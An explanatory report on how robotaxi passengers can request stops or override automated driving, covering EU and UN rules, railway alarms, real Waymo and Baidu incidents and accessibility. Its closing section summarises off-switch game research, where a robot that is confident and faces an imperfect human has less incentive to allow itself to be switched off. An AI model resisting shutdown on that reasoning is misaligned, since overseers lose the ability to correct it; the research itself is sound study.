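If a passenger feels sick and asks the car to pull over, the software looks for a suitable place, plans a path to it, signals to other drivers and brakes. The passenger gets out once the car has stopped.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, treats such a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle must come to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If the car keeps its speed until it has to brake, the wait is:

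time to standstill = (d − v² / 2a) / v + v / a

Here d is the distance to the stopping place, v is the car's speed and a is its braking rate. The formula leaves out the time the software needs to find a place. With a set to the regulation's 4 metres per second squared, three invented cases work out like this:

| Where the passenger asks | If the car brakes at once | If the car goes on to a better place |
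|---|---|---|
| City street at 50 km/h, with a free kerb 60 metres ahead | Stops in the traffic lane after 24 metres and 3.5 seconds | Stops at the kerb after 6.1 seconds |
| Tunnel at 80 km/h, with a lay-by 1 km ahead, beyond the exit | Stops in the tunnel after 62 metres and 5.6 seconds | Stops in the lay-by after 48 seconds |
| Railway crossing at 50 km/h, with the tracks 15 metres ahead | Stops on the tracks after 24 metres and 3.5 seconds | Stops beyond the tracks after 5.6 seconds |

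On the city street, stopping at the better place adds less than three seconds and keeps the car out of the way of traffic. If the nearest free kerb were 300 metres away, the passenger would wait about 23 seconds and might conclude that the button was broken. The EU regulation requires the car to signal to the people inside, as well as to other road users, that it is going to stop. This matters because a passenger who thinks the request has failed may do something more drastic, such as trying to open a door.

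Whether the car should stop in the tunnel depends on why the passenger asked. A sick passenger can probably wait 48 seconds for a lay-by in the open air. A passenger in a burning car may not be able to wait, although stopping in the tunnel would leave people on foot among moving vehicles and smoke. With a single button, the ADS cannot distinguish the two cases unless the car has its own smoke sensor. A separate emergency control would help, as would a worker who could ask what was wrong.

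At the railway crossing, the car should briefly delay even an emergency stop. In the example, the tracks take up 10 metres and the car is 5 metres long, so it has to travel 30 metres before its rear is clear. That takes 2.2 seconds, and the car can then brake normally. Braking twice as hard would stop it in 12 metres, just short of the tracks, but the EU regulation allows harder braking in this manoeuvre only for severe failures of the ADS or the vehicle, not for a passenger's request alone.

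If the car is already stuck on the tracks, stopping is useless and the passengers need to get out. The EU regulation requires that, in an emergency, automatically operated doors unlock by themselves when it is safe, and that passengers can get out of a stationary vehicle through a door or an emergency exit. The second requirement matters more here because software that has misjudged the scene could also misjudge whether it is safe to unlock the doors.

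Some shuttles carry people who are standing or not wearing seat belts. Where no specific traffic rules apply, the EU regulation normally limits these shuttles' combined braking and cornering to 2.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a shuttle needs about 40 metres and 5.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. It may exceed the limit in an emergency, but if one person presses a button that triggers hard braking, the stop could throw another who is standing to the floor.

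Under the EU regulation, a stopped car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Self-checks are good at confirming that a sensor works again, but they cannot show that a passenger no longer feels threatened, so a sensible design would have a worker ask the passenger before the car set off.

### Commanding a manoeuvre

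A pull-over request ends the trip, and a new destination may not change the next hundred metres. Researchers have looked for something in between. In the 2000s, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed Conduct-by-Wire, a concept in which a driver chooses manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a turn, and the vehicle steers and brakes. They designed it for drivers, but it could also suit a passenger who has no pedals.

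A car could offer a few commands, such as "wait here", "leave more room" or "change lane". When a passenger chooses one, the ADS checks that it can carry out the manoeuvre safely, picks the moment and plans the path. The ADS delays a lane change if a van is alongside, but if the lane ahead is closed, it rejects the command and gives the passenger the reason.

If the car were behind a school bus with its stop arm out, a passenger could choose "wait here". The car would then stay behind the stop arm instead of looking for a kerb beyond it. The passenger would not have to work out what the software had got wrong, just as a remote worker can refuse a plan without doing so.

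The ADS could reasonably treat commands differently according to their risk. It can often accept "wait here" after a brief check for traffic close behind. "Go" needs a full check, because an impatient passenger may want the car to enter a gap that is too small. Either check could fail if the ADS missed a cyclist.

EU law already gives some of these powers to a person inside the vehicle, though not to an ordinary passenger. The European Commission's regulation describes an on-board operator, who may change the route or the stopping points, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, and, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, request a move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. The ADS carries out every movement, so the operator does not drive. The law therefore already contains a design for a passenger command, and the operator presumably differs from an ordinary passenger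 in training and responsibility.

### Brief interventions that leave the automation on

The other option is to let a person briefly control the car directly, with the ADS ready to resume. A 2003 NASA report by Frank Flemisch and others compared this shared control to riding a horse. A rider can hold the reins tightly or loosely, and the horse avoids obstacles either way.

A passenger might press a brake control to slow the car near a group of children. The automated driving system would keep steering and checking for hazards, and would return to its planned speed after the passenger let go. Unlike a takeover, this would not make the passenger responsible for the rest of the driving.

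A passenger who brakes briefly changes the car's movement without correcting the software's error. If the software has wrongly registered the school bus's signals as off, the car may drive on as soon as the passenger releases the brake. To prevent this, the passenger would have to hold the brake until the bus left, or the software would have to treat the intervention as a sign of a possible error. One sensible rule would be for the car to check with a remote worker before resuming, since passengers who brake without being asked have probably noticed a problem or become frightened.

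Regulators are discussing a related design for cars with a driver's seat. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in late September 2026 that an ADS should reduce its control gradually as a person takes over, and could increase it again if the car's movement became unsafe. If a person asks to take over but is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the ADS could cancel the handover and resume driving. It would have to tell the person promptly that it had done so, and why.

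These proposals would make a failed takeover less dangerous. They would also let the ADS decide whether a person is fit to correct it, even when the person has seen something the system has not detected.

### The railway passenger alarm

Railways have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A passenger who pulls an alarm may have a good reason but cannot see the track ahead and may not know that the train is in a tunnel or on a bridge. The EU's technical specification for locomotives and passenger trains therefore distinguishes two situations.

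When the train is at a platform or leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly and the train stops completely. The most likely emergency there is a person caught in a door, and the platform is a good place to get out. The driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped.

The driver can postpone the stop only when the train is away from a platform. The alarm then alerts the driver, who has about ten seconds to acknowledge it. If the driver does so, the train can continue to a suitable place, such as the next station; otherwise, it brakes automatically. The driver can also override the automatic braking at any time.

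The passenger can tell, from where they raised the alarm, that the driver has acknowledged it. On many trains the driver can also talk to the passenger and find out what has happened. A driver who postpones the stop therefore knows the track ahead and either knows the reason for the alarm or can ask.

In a robotaxi, that knowledge is split between the ADS and a remote worker. The ADS has the map and sensor data but may have no information about why the passenger wants to stop. The remote worker can ask the passenger but may be busy with another car. A company could copy the railway rule by giving a worker ten seconds to answer an emergency request and stopping the car if nobody did. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 139 metres in that time. This delay is tolerable in many emergencies but would be much too long if the passenger had seen the car heading for a pedestrian.

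The platform rule seems easier to transfer. If a passenger demands a stop just as the car pulls away from the kerb, there is little reason to delay the stop, because somebody's coat or hand may be caught in the door and the car is moving slowly beside a place where people can get out. The railway comparison is weaker in moving traffic, because signals keep other trains away from a stopped train, whereas a car that stops in its lane relies on the drivers behind it to react.

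### What EU law gives passengers

The main passenger provisions are in section 6 of Annex II to the European Commission's 2022 regulation:

| Point | What the vehicle must provide | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Adequate information for occupants | Wherever they need it for safe operation and about safety hazards |
| 6.2 | A way to call a remote operator by sound and video, with unambiguous signs | If a remote operator is part of the safety design |
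| 6.3 | A way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle | None |
| 6.3(a) | Automatic unlocking of automatically operated doors | In an emergency, when it is safe |
| 6.3(b) | A way out of a stationary vehicle | In an emergency |
| 6.4 | Camera views of the cabin and the surroundings for the remote operator | If a remote operator is part of the safety design |
| 6.5 | Remote opening of the powered passenger door | If a remote operator is part of the safety design |

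The central provision requires that occupants have "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the fully automated vehicle". This gives them a right to ask for a stop, but the text sets no time limit for it and does not require a separate button for an immediate one. The automated driving system can comply by driving on to the safest place, which is sensible at a railway crossing but also makes it easy for a company to excuse a slow response.

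The records that the regulation requires also do little to show whether the car responded to a passenger's request. The ADS must record 17 kinds of event, including messages to and from a remote operator and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, but not the request itself. If the car stops, the record should contain the manoeuvre and, as appropriate, the reason for it, but if the car does not respond, the passenger may have no required record to support a complaint. Adding the request to the list would be a small change and would let investigators measure how long the car took to respond.

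The regulation gives passengers no right to steer or brake. A dual mode vehicle, which has one mode for a human driver and one for the ADS, may switch modes only when stationary. This is stricter than the rules for Level 3 cars, where a driver can take over at motorway speed. A vehicle not designed for ordinary manual driving may still be driven manually for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but at no more than 6 km/h.

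The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, does not change these passenger provisions. It amends some definitions and adds an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It also starts to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, but for now only for valet parking, so the limit still applies to robotaxis.

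The new annex covers what happens when a person inside touches the controls. If the system allows occupants while it parks the car, the manufacturer must take measures against foreseeable misuse, and recognised misuse must lead directly to a minimal risk condition. If the system does not allow occupants, it must operate only when no person or animal is inside.

In one of the annex's tests, a person intervenes with the driving controls while the car is moving. The ADS must then continue the driving task "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". Two cars could therefore both pass while responding differently to the same grab at the wheel. That flexibility is tolerable in a car park, where speeds are low, but robotaxi passengers would be better served by one predictable response because they may ride in a different company's car every week.

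### The UN text and its legal status

The UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, which belong to a different agreement. The draft regulation covers buses and goods vehicles as well as cars.

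Passengers in driverless vehicles without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. The UN requirement is close to the EU's rule, which also describes a request. It goes further than the American industry recommendation in one respect, because a vehicle that offered only an emergency call would not meet it.

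Much of the June package concerns vehicles that passengers cannot drive. WP.29 also amended around ninety existing regulations, partly to accommodate designs without traditional driver controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. In such a vehicle, the stop request may be the strongest control passengers have.

Regulation 185, which was put to a vote in June, will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and notified those countries on 30 July, and they have six months from the notification to object. Connected Automated Driving had expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after the vote.

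It is therefore still a draft in late 2026, although several large markets have endorsed it and a successful objection looks unlikely. Even after adoption, it will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

The details of passenger control will probably keep changing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document for adoption in March 2027 and a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. In July, the experts postponed further work on cases where the ADS's choice of stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the car moved again. These cases are relevant to stop requests because a passenger may ask for a stop in good faith and the ADS may then choose a blind bend.

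The countries that proposed gradual handovers also worry that readers could take the current wording to mean that the ADS must start handing over whenever a user asks to drive. For some systems, they want the ADS to start only if it determines that the user is available to drive. This would protect a passenger who had just woken up, but what appears to be a right to take over would become another request that the ADS could refuse.

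### Vehicles without manual controls in the United States

American federal rules on vehicles without manual controls have mostly concerned crash protection. NHTSA's older standards assumed manual controls such as a steering wheel, so it was unclear how manufacturers should apply them to vehicles that had none. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a 2022 rule clarified this and kept the required level of protection the same. The rule covers protection in a crash but does not require a way for passengers to stop the car beforehand.

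Other federal standards assumed a human driver. The brake standard, for instance, called for a foot control, which a Zoox vehicle does not have. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption that let it demonstrate its vehicles on public roads. The exemption applies only to Zoox and does not settle what control passengers should have in place of the pedal.

The global technical regulation could eventually fill that gap. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft, including any conflicts with existing American standards, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United States is now expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text. If it decides it cannot, it must explain why in writing. The June vote alone therefore does not impose new duties on American robotaxi companies.

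NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on the interface between people and the vehicle, accessible design and remote assistance. Accessible design affects stop requests because a blind passenger may be unable to find a button on a touchscreen.

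## What passengers can and cannot do in an emergency

How useful a passenger's controls are in an emergency depends mostly on how much time there is. The times in this table are rough:

| Emergency | Time available | What a passenger can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent collision | Up to about 3 seconds | Nothing reliable |
| Developing hazard, such as floodwater, railway tracks or a closed road | A few seconds to a minute | Notice it and demand a stop |
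| Car already stopped | Minutes to hours | Leave, call for help or ask for the car to move |

### When a crash is seconds away

Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a robotaxi going 50 km/h. If the car brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 12 metres. A passenger would first have to notice the child, realise that the car was not braking, and find and press a button. If that took two seconds, the car would already have reached the child.

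distance needed = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the time the passenger takes to act and a is the braking rate. At 50 km/h, the car needs 40 metres to stop if the passenger takes two seconds to act, and 68 metres if the passenger takes four seconds, perhaps because the button is an icon on a touchscreen. At 100 km/h the distances are 104 and 159 metres.

Drivers in takeover experiments often responded within one to three seconds, but they were sitting at the controls and usually got an alert. A passenger has neither advantage, so in a sudden emergency only the car can act in time.

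### Water on the road

In May 2026 a storm flooded parts of Atlanta while Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer, was riding in a Waymo. Her employer, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), reported that her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. It first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and took five to ten minutes to get out. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge. Knudsen said the Waymo took the right lane, which had more water, while cars in the left lane were getting through more easily.

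This sequence of events comes from Knudsen. Waymo confirmed that "a handful" of its cars got into difficulty and that one needed recovery, and it suspended service in the city. Knudsen also said that an agent twice had to reverse her car out of the water, but Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its vehicles "are not remotely piloted". Both statements could be true if the agent proposed a reverse path and the ADS drove it, which a passenger inside the car could not distinguish from remote driving.

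Knudsen received a notification to expect roadside support in 54 minutes. After she spoke to a customer service representative, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes.

In WSB-TV's *Here's why a Waymo stopped driving when it hit floodwaters* (2026), Knudsen recalled that the car did not slow as much as she expected before it hit the water. Passengers often discover errors this way, but it uses up most of the available time. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at a gentle 4 metres per second squared has to start about 31 metres before the water. A passenger who waits to see whether it will brake notices the mistake too late for a gentle stop. If the emergency control brakes twice as hard, the car needs about 15 metres, which leaves the passenger about one second to press it.

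A cabin display could give passengers more time by showing what the car plans to do. If the screen showed the car continuing at full speed through standing water, a passenger could object while the car was still 100 metres from the water.

Passengers can misjudge the depth of water too. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV that Waymo's cars, like human drivers, can struggle to tell how deep a puddle is. Knudsen's best evidence under the bridge was probably the other traffic, since she could see which lane was moving.

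Waymo had recalled its fleet over flooded roads earlier that month, but the interim remedy did not keep her car out of the water. The company said the storm had flooded Atlanta before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main, which would trigger no weather alert. In November, Waymo also paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

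### Railway tracks and closed roads

On 7 January 2026 a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix, Arizona, and a bystander filmed its passenger getting out as a train approached. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes trains coming from both directions. GDN Online reports that the video shows a train stopping at a station a few metres from the car, and that a transit agency employee had noticed and reported the car.

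The passenger was right to leave, since staying meant trusting software that had just stopped the car on the tracks. The car then moved again and drove down the tracks near another train, according to Boston 25 News' *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle*. The site was under construction, and the line had opened there within the past year, so the software may have misread the layout.

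A car that starts moving while someone is climbing out could drag them, so it should stay still while anyone is in the doorway, even on railway tracks. Once everyone is safely away, it should drive off the tracks.

On a closed road, a car may instead keep driving when stopping might be safer. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade describes a ride along Highway 101 near San Francisco in May. He said his Waymo tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with somebody shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

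The details of the pursuit come from Slade, but official records also contain evidence of the general problem. They show seven such cases on Bay Area roads in one day that month, and Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars.

ABC7 does not mention whether Slade tried to stop the car. An ordinary pull-over request might not have helped much, because the ADS would have kept driving while it looked for a suitable place. A control that stopped the car immediately would have been more useful, because Slade could hear the officer's order and could have carried it out himself when the car did not respond. Stopping there would also have been safer than stopping in an open freeway lane, though workers and their vehicles might have been nearby.

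### When the car has stopped and nobody answers

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis came to a halt in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to Courthouse News, police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos in which other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

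Police also said passengers had been able to get out safely, but some riders found this difficult. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a man named Lu, whose car stopped in the middle of the city's Third Ring Road with large lorries speeding past on both sides. He said he spent nearly two hours there and that the car's SOS system was useless. His video shows repeated calls to the number on the rear screen cutting off automatically. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a rider called Luka, possibly the same man, who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service. The staff asked him to stay in the car.

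As in San Francisco's power outage, many cars had stopped at once, so a surge of calls probably explains much of the wait.

A traffic officer said that riders could open the doors, but that some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead, The Express Tribune reported. Another passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, and the screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, then opened the door and left.

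Both choices seem reasonable. A rider who gets out after a corner may be a few steps from the pavement, while one who gets out in the middle of a ring road may have to cross a lane of lorries. The rear-end collisions suggest that staying in a stationary car on a fast road is dangerous too. Yet according to TechRadar, the screens showed instructions to remain aboard. A better message would depend on where the car had stopped, and the car could store it so that it appeared even without a network connection.

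### Threats from outside the car

In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco with two other passengers when a man began screaming at their Waymo. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the attack lasted about six minutes and that a police report supported Fulop's account.

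The passengers called 911 and Waymo. The company told them it would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. Bystanders distracted the attacker by cheering him on, and when he moved away from the car, it could drive off. Police arrived shortly afterwards. Waymo confirmed that its support staff had stayed on the phone, and called the incident a "rare occurrence".

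Sherman Watson described a more violent attack on 9 May. According to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which retells a San Francisco Chronicle report, a man grabbed the front bumper of Watson's Waymo at about 3:30 a.m. He and a second man then struck the windscreen with stick-like objects until it cracked in front of Watson, who was in the front passenger seat. A remote worker had noticed the car was not moving and called the police. Watson asked the support team to move the car, but they refused because the men were blocking it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn.

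For passengers in this position, most of the usual emergency controls are useless or harmful. A stop button would help the attackers, and so would doors that unlock whenever the car stops. Running away is risky when somebody outside is trying the door handles.

Waymo's refusal to drive at a person is defensible, because a car that pushed through a crowd could kill someone who was merely in the way. The car could instead reverse if the road behind is clear, as a human driver might. Staff could sound the horn or announce over a loudspeaker that the police are coming. A company could also let passengers use the horn, though some would sound it for fun, even late at night.

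Riders disagree about how safe they are during such incidents. In 2024 Amina Green filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and harassed her. She felt "like a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing car with a driver. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded another rider, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, banged on the windows and told him to open up. They left after about five minutes. He said he felt safe, because a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Fulop, by contrast, stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

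Their different reactions may partly reflect what the attackers did. A locked car protects its passengers only until its windows break, and Fulop thought his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window. Blocking a robotaxi is also easy to copy. In November, police and Waymo officials said that a man in Denver had been trapping the company's cars and throwing cartons of eggs at them, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

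### Riders who are asleep, ill or unable to respond

Everyone in the incidents above was awake and could use a phone, but Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on his way home from a birthday party. A remote worker repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

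Such calls are common enough that Austin's police and firefighters call them "sleepers". The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that the city recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, but dispatchers have to treat a call as a possible heart attack if the remote worker cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco has not released its own figures.

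The numbers are small for a service that gave 15 million rides in 2025, but they include only passengers whom staff could not wake. Most people who doze off in a taxi presumably wake when it stops or when somebody speaks to them, but they cannot notice floodwater while they are asleep. There must therefore be many more rides on which nobody is ready to act than there are emergency calls.

Illness, alcohol or drugs can also incapacitate passengers. At least two women have given birth in Waymo cars. In one of those cases, in San Francisco in December 2025, the car detected "unusual activity" and a remote worker called the passenger, then contacted 911. The passenger did not have to find a button to get help.

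Other passengers are awake but have trouble judging the road. A child may not recognise a hazard, and an adult who has never driven may not realise that the car is approaching one too fast. In a cabin with facing seats, some riders have their backs to the road. A blind passenger may be the first to smell smoke but cannot see whether it is safe to get out. Tandon and colleagues note that passengers with visual impairments may need sound or touch to find and enter a car, and that simpler instructions may help those with cognitive disabilities. This help would matter even more in an emergency.

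### What a car must provide

A robotaxi has to be safe enough without any action from its passengers, because riders may be asleep and the car makes many trips with nobody inside. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into moving water. There was no passenger to spot the flood or press an emergency button.

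The controls should also work for someone who cannot see them or make small, precise movements. A large raised button in the same place in every car would be easier to find in smoke or darkness than an icon on a touchscreen. It could confirm a press with a vibration, a spoken message and text, so that deaf and blind passengers would both know it had worked. Zoox puts its emergency call above the passenger, on a screen and in its app. A rider who cannot reach one may be able to use another, and the overhead button doesn't require a charged phone.

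A company could test its design by asking volunteers to find and use the controls blindfolded, in thick gloves, and from every seat. The volunteers should include older and disabled people, and the company should record how many succeed within ten seconds without instructions. An average time doesn't show how many people never find the button, just as average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take.

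Passengers must still be able to get out and call for help when the driving software, the network or the main battery fails. A mechanical door release would let many passengers get out, but a wheelchair user may also need a ramp that works without power and a clear place to lower it. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a car that parks by an accessible kerb without recognising that construction equipment is blocking the way. To keep emergency calls working, the car could carry a separate battery and a connection on a second mobile network. It could also transfer a call to the public emergency service if nobody answers within a short time.

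A passenger under attack wants the doors locked against people outside, but an unconscious passenger needs a paramedic to be able to open them. One solution is an inside handle that always works when the car is stationary, plus an outside lock that the passenger, a remote worker or emergency services can release. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants companies to standardise how responders open the doors, immobilise the vehicle and contact staff. He said firefighters on a four-minute response cannot stop to research each company's vehicle.

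### When an alert passenger notices first

The strongest reason to give passengers an effective emergency control is that they sometimes have information that neither the car nor its remote staff has used. Slade heard the officer shouting, and Knudsen saw which lane other cars were using. A passenger may also smell burning plastic or realise that a companion has stopped breathing.

Suppose a fleet's software misses 100 developing hazards in a year. In 40 cases the car is empty. In half of the other 60, a passenger is awake and watching the road, and a third of those passengers act in time. Passengers would therefore prevent ten of the 100 incidents. That is far too few for a company to rely on, but enough to justify a stop button if needless stops cause less harm than the ten incidents would have.

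Passengers can provide useful information even when there is no time to press anything. After Knudsen's car got stuck in the church car park, about 15 minutes passed before it drove into the next flood. A support worker could have asked her what the streets looked like and whether she wanted to continue. She might have suggested waiting, or asked for the human driver then instead of after the third flood.

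## Should passengers be able to override the car?

Passengers in driverless cars can usually only make requests, such as for a new destination or a place to pull over. An override would let them overrule the automated driving system (ADS), even when its decision was right.

The case for an override rests on three claims: passengers bear the risk, they may have information the car lacks, and nobody should keep them in a moving vehicle against their will. All three seem true, but they justify different amounts of control.

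### Who bears the risk

If a robotaxi drives into floodwater, the passenger bears the physical risk, rather than the people who designed the software. Adults normally decide which risks to take with their own bodies, so it seems odd that someone inside a malfunctioning car should have less say over it than a company hundreds of miles away.

But bearing a risk doesn't entitle a person to take control. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, and hardly anyone thinks they should be able to overrule the pilot. A supporter of override could answer that a pilot shares the passengers' fate and can hear them shout, whereas a robotaxi has no such person on board. The company may also have different priorities from its rider. Waymo had a defensible reason for not driving Doug Fulop away from his attacker, but Fulop bore the risk of staying.

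The better objection is that riders don't bear the whole risk. A cyclist next to the car could also be hurt, but has no control over it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user should be able to insist on an order that endangers only the user. People nearby cannot consent to a risk in the same way, so the machine should be able to refuse an order that endangers them.

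This is a good reason not to let riders steer, but a weaker reason not to let them stop the car, because a car that has misread the road may already be endangering other people. When Elliot Slade's Waymo sped through a construction zone, any workers there would probably have been safer if he had stopped it.

### What riders know and what they get wrong

Slade had also heard an order to stop that the ADS apparently did not act on. Riders have even better information about themselves, since no camera can reliably detect that someone is about to be sick or has just realised that a fellow passenger is dangerous.

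Passengers have a much worse view of the road than the car does. A passenger who looks up from a phone may see a lorry alarmingly close and not realise that the car has been tracking it for ten seconds. Some passengers will also object to driving that is safe but unfamiliar, such as braking later than they would.

Even trained people can make things worse by overriding a machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Automatic systems had started pumping emergency cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. A rider with far less training could make the same kind of mistake by grabbing the wheel because the next lane looks empty.

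Supporters of a stop button can reply that the operators switched off a safety system, which a stop button doesn't have to do. The rider only signals that something is wrong, and the automated driving system decides how to respond.

### Leaving the car

A taxi driver who ignored repeated requests to stop and let a passenger out would frighten most people, and might be committing a crime. A robotaxi passenger has the same interest in being able to get out, however well the car is driving, so this argument for letting passengers stop the car doesn't depend on their being good judges of traffic.

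It also doesn't justify stopping instantly wherever the car is. Letting somebody out in the middle lane of a motorway could kill them, and a human driver would carry on to the next exit. But a delay with no time limit, which EU law seems to allow, can become confinement. A car could reasonably drive on for a minute if it told the passenger where it would stop and then stopped there.

Passengers may also disagree. If one passenger wants to stop on a deserted road and another is afraid of that person, stopping could trap the frightened passenger. A button cannot resolve this, but a support worker who can see and hear the cabin may be able to.

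People could also misuse a stop control in less sinister ways. A child might press it out of curiosity, or a drunk passenger might stop the car for fun. The company usually knows who booked the ride and could charge for obvious abuse, as some railways fine people who pull the alarm without good reason. But a large charge would be a mistake, because it would also make an honest passenger hesitate to stop a car heading for a flooded road.

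### When a machine has reason to defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used game theory to study when a machine would have a reason to let a person turn it off. In their game, a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a human, but the robot is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

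Switching off is worth 0 to the human. Carrying out the plan is worth U, which may be positive or negative. The robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here p(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's probability distribution for U. The first part is the value of letting the human decide, and the second is the best the robot can do by deciding alone.

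Suppose a car plans to continue a trip. It estimates a 90% chance that continuing is worth 10 to the rider and a 10% chance that it is worth −50, perhaps because the rider has fallen ill. Continuing without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the car defers to a rider who always chooses correctly, the good trips continue and the bad ones end, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The car's incentive to defer is the difference, 5.

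With a perfectly rational human, the incentive is never negative. If the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad for the human, the incentive is always positive, even when the robot is nearly sure the plan is good. Human error changes this. If riders make the wrong choice at the same rate whether the trip is good or bad, the example gives:

| Car's confidence that continuing is right | Value of continuing without asking | Value of deferring to a perfect rider | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
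|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | About 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | About 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | About 0.5% |

A rider who is wrong one time in ten is worth obeying in the first row but not in the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the same trade-off in a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

μ is the robot's average estimate of U, the plan's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, which measures the robot's uncertainty. p′(U) is how much more likely the human becomes to allow the plan as its value rises, so it roughly measures good judgement. C is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend on what is at stake, but not when the robot has a strong expectation and the human might reverse it more or less at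 random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is as good as anyone's.

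This trade-off also appears in later papers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance, in which a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports that when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

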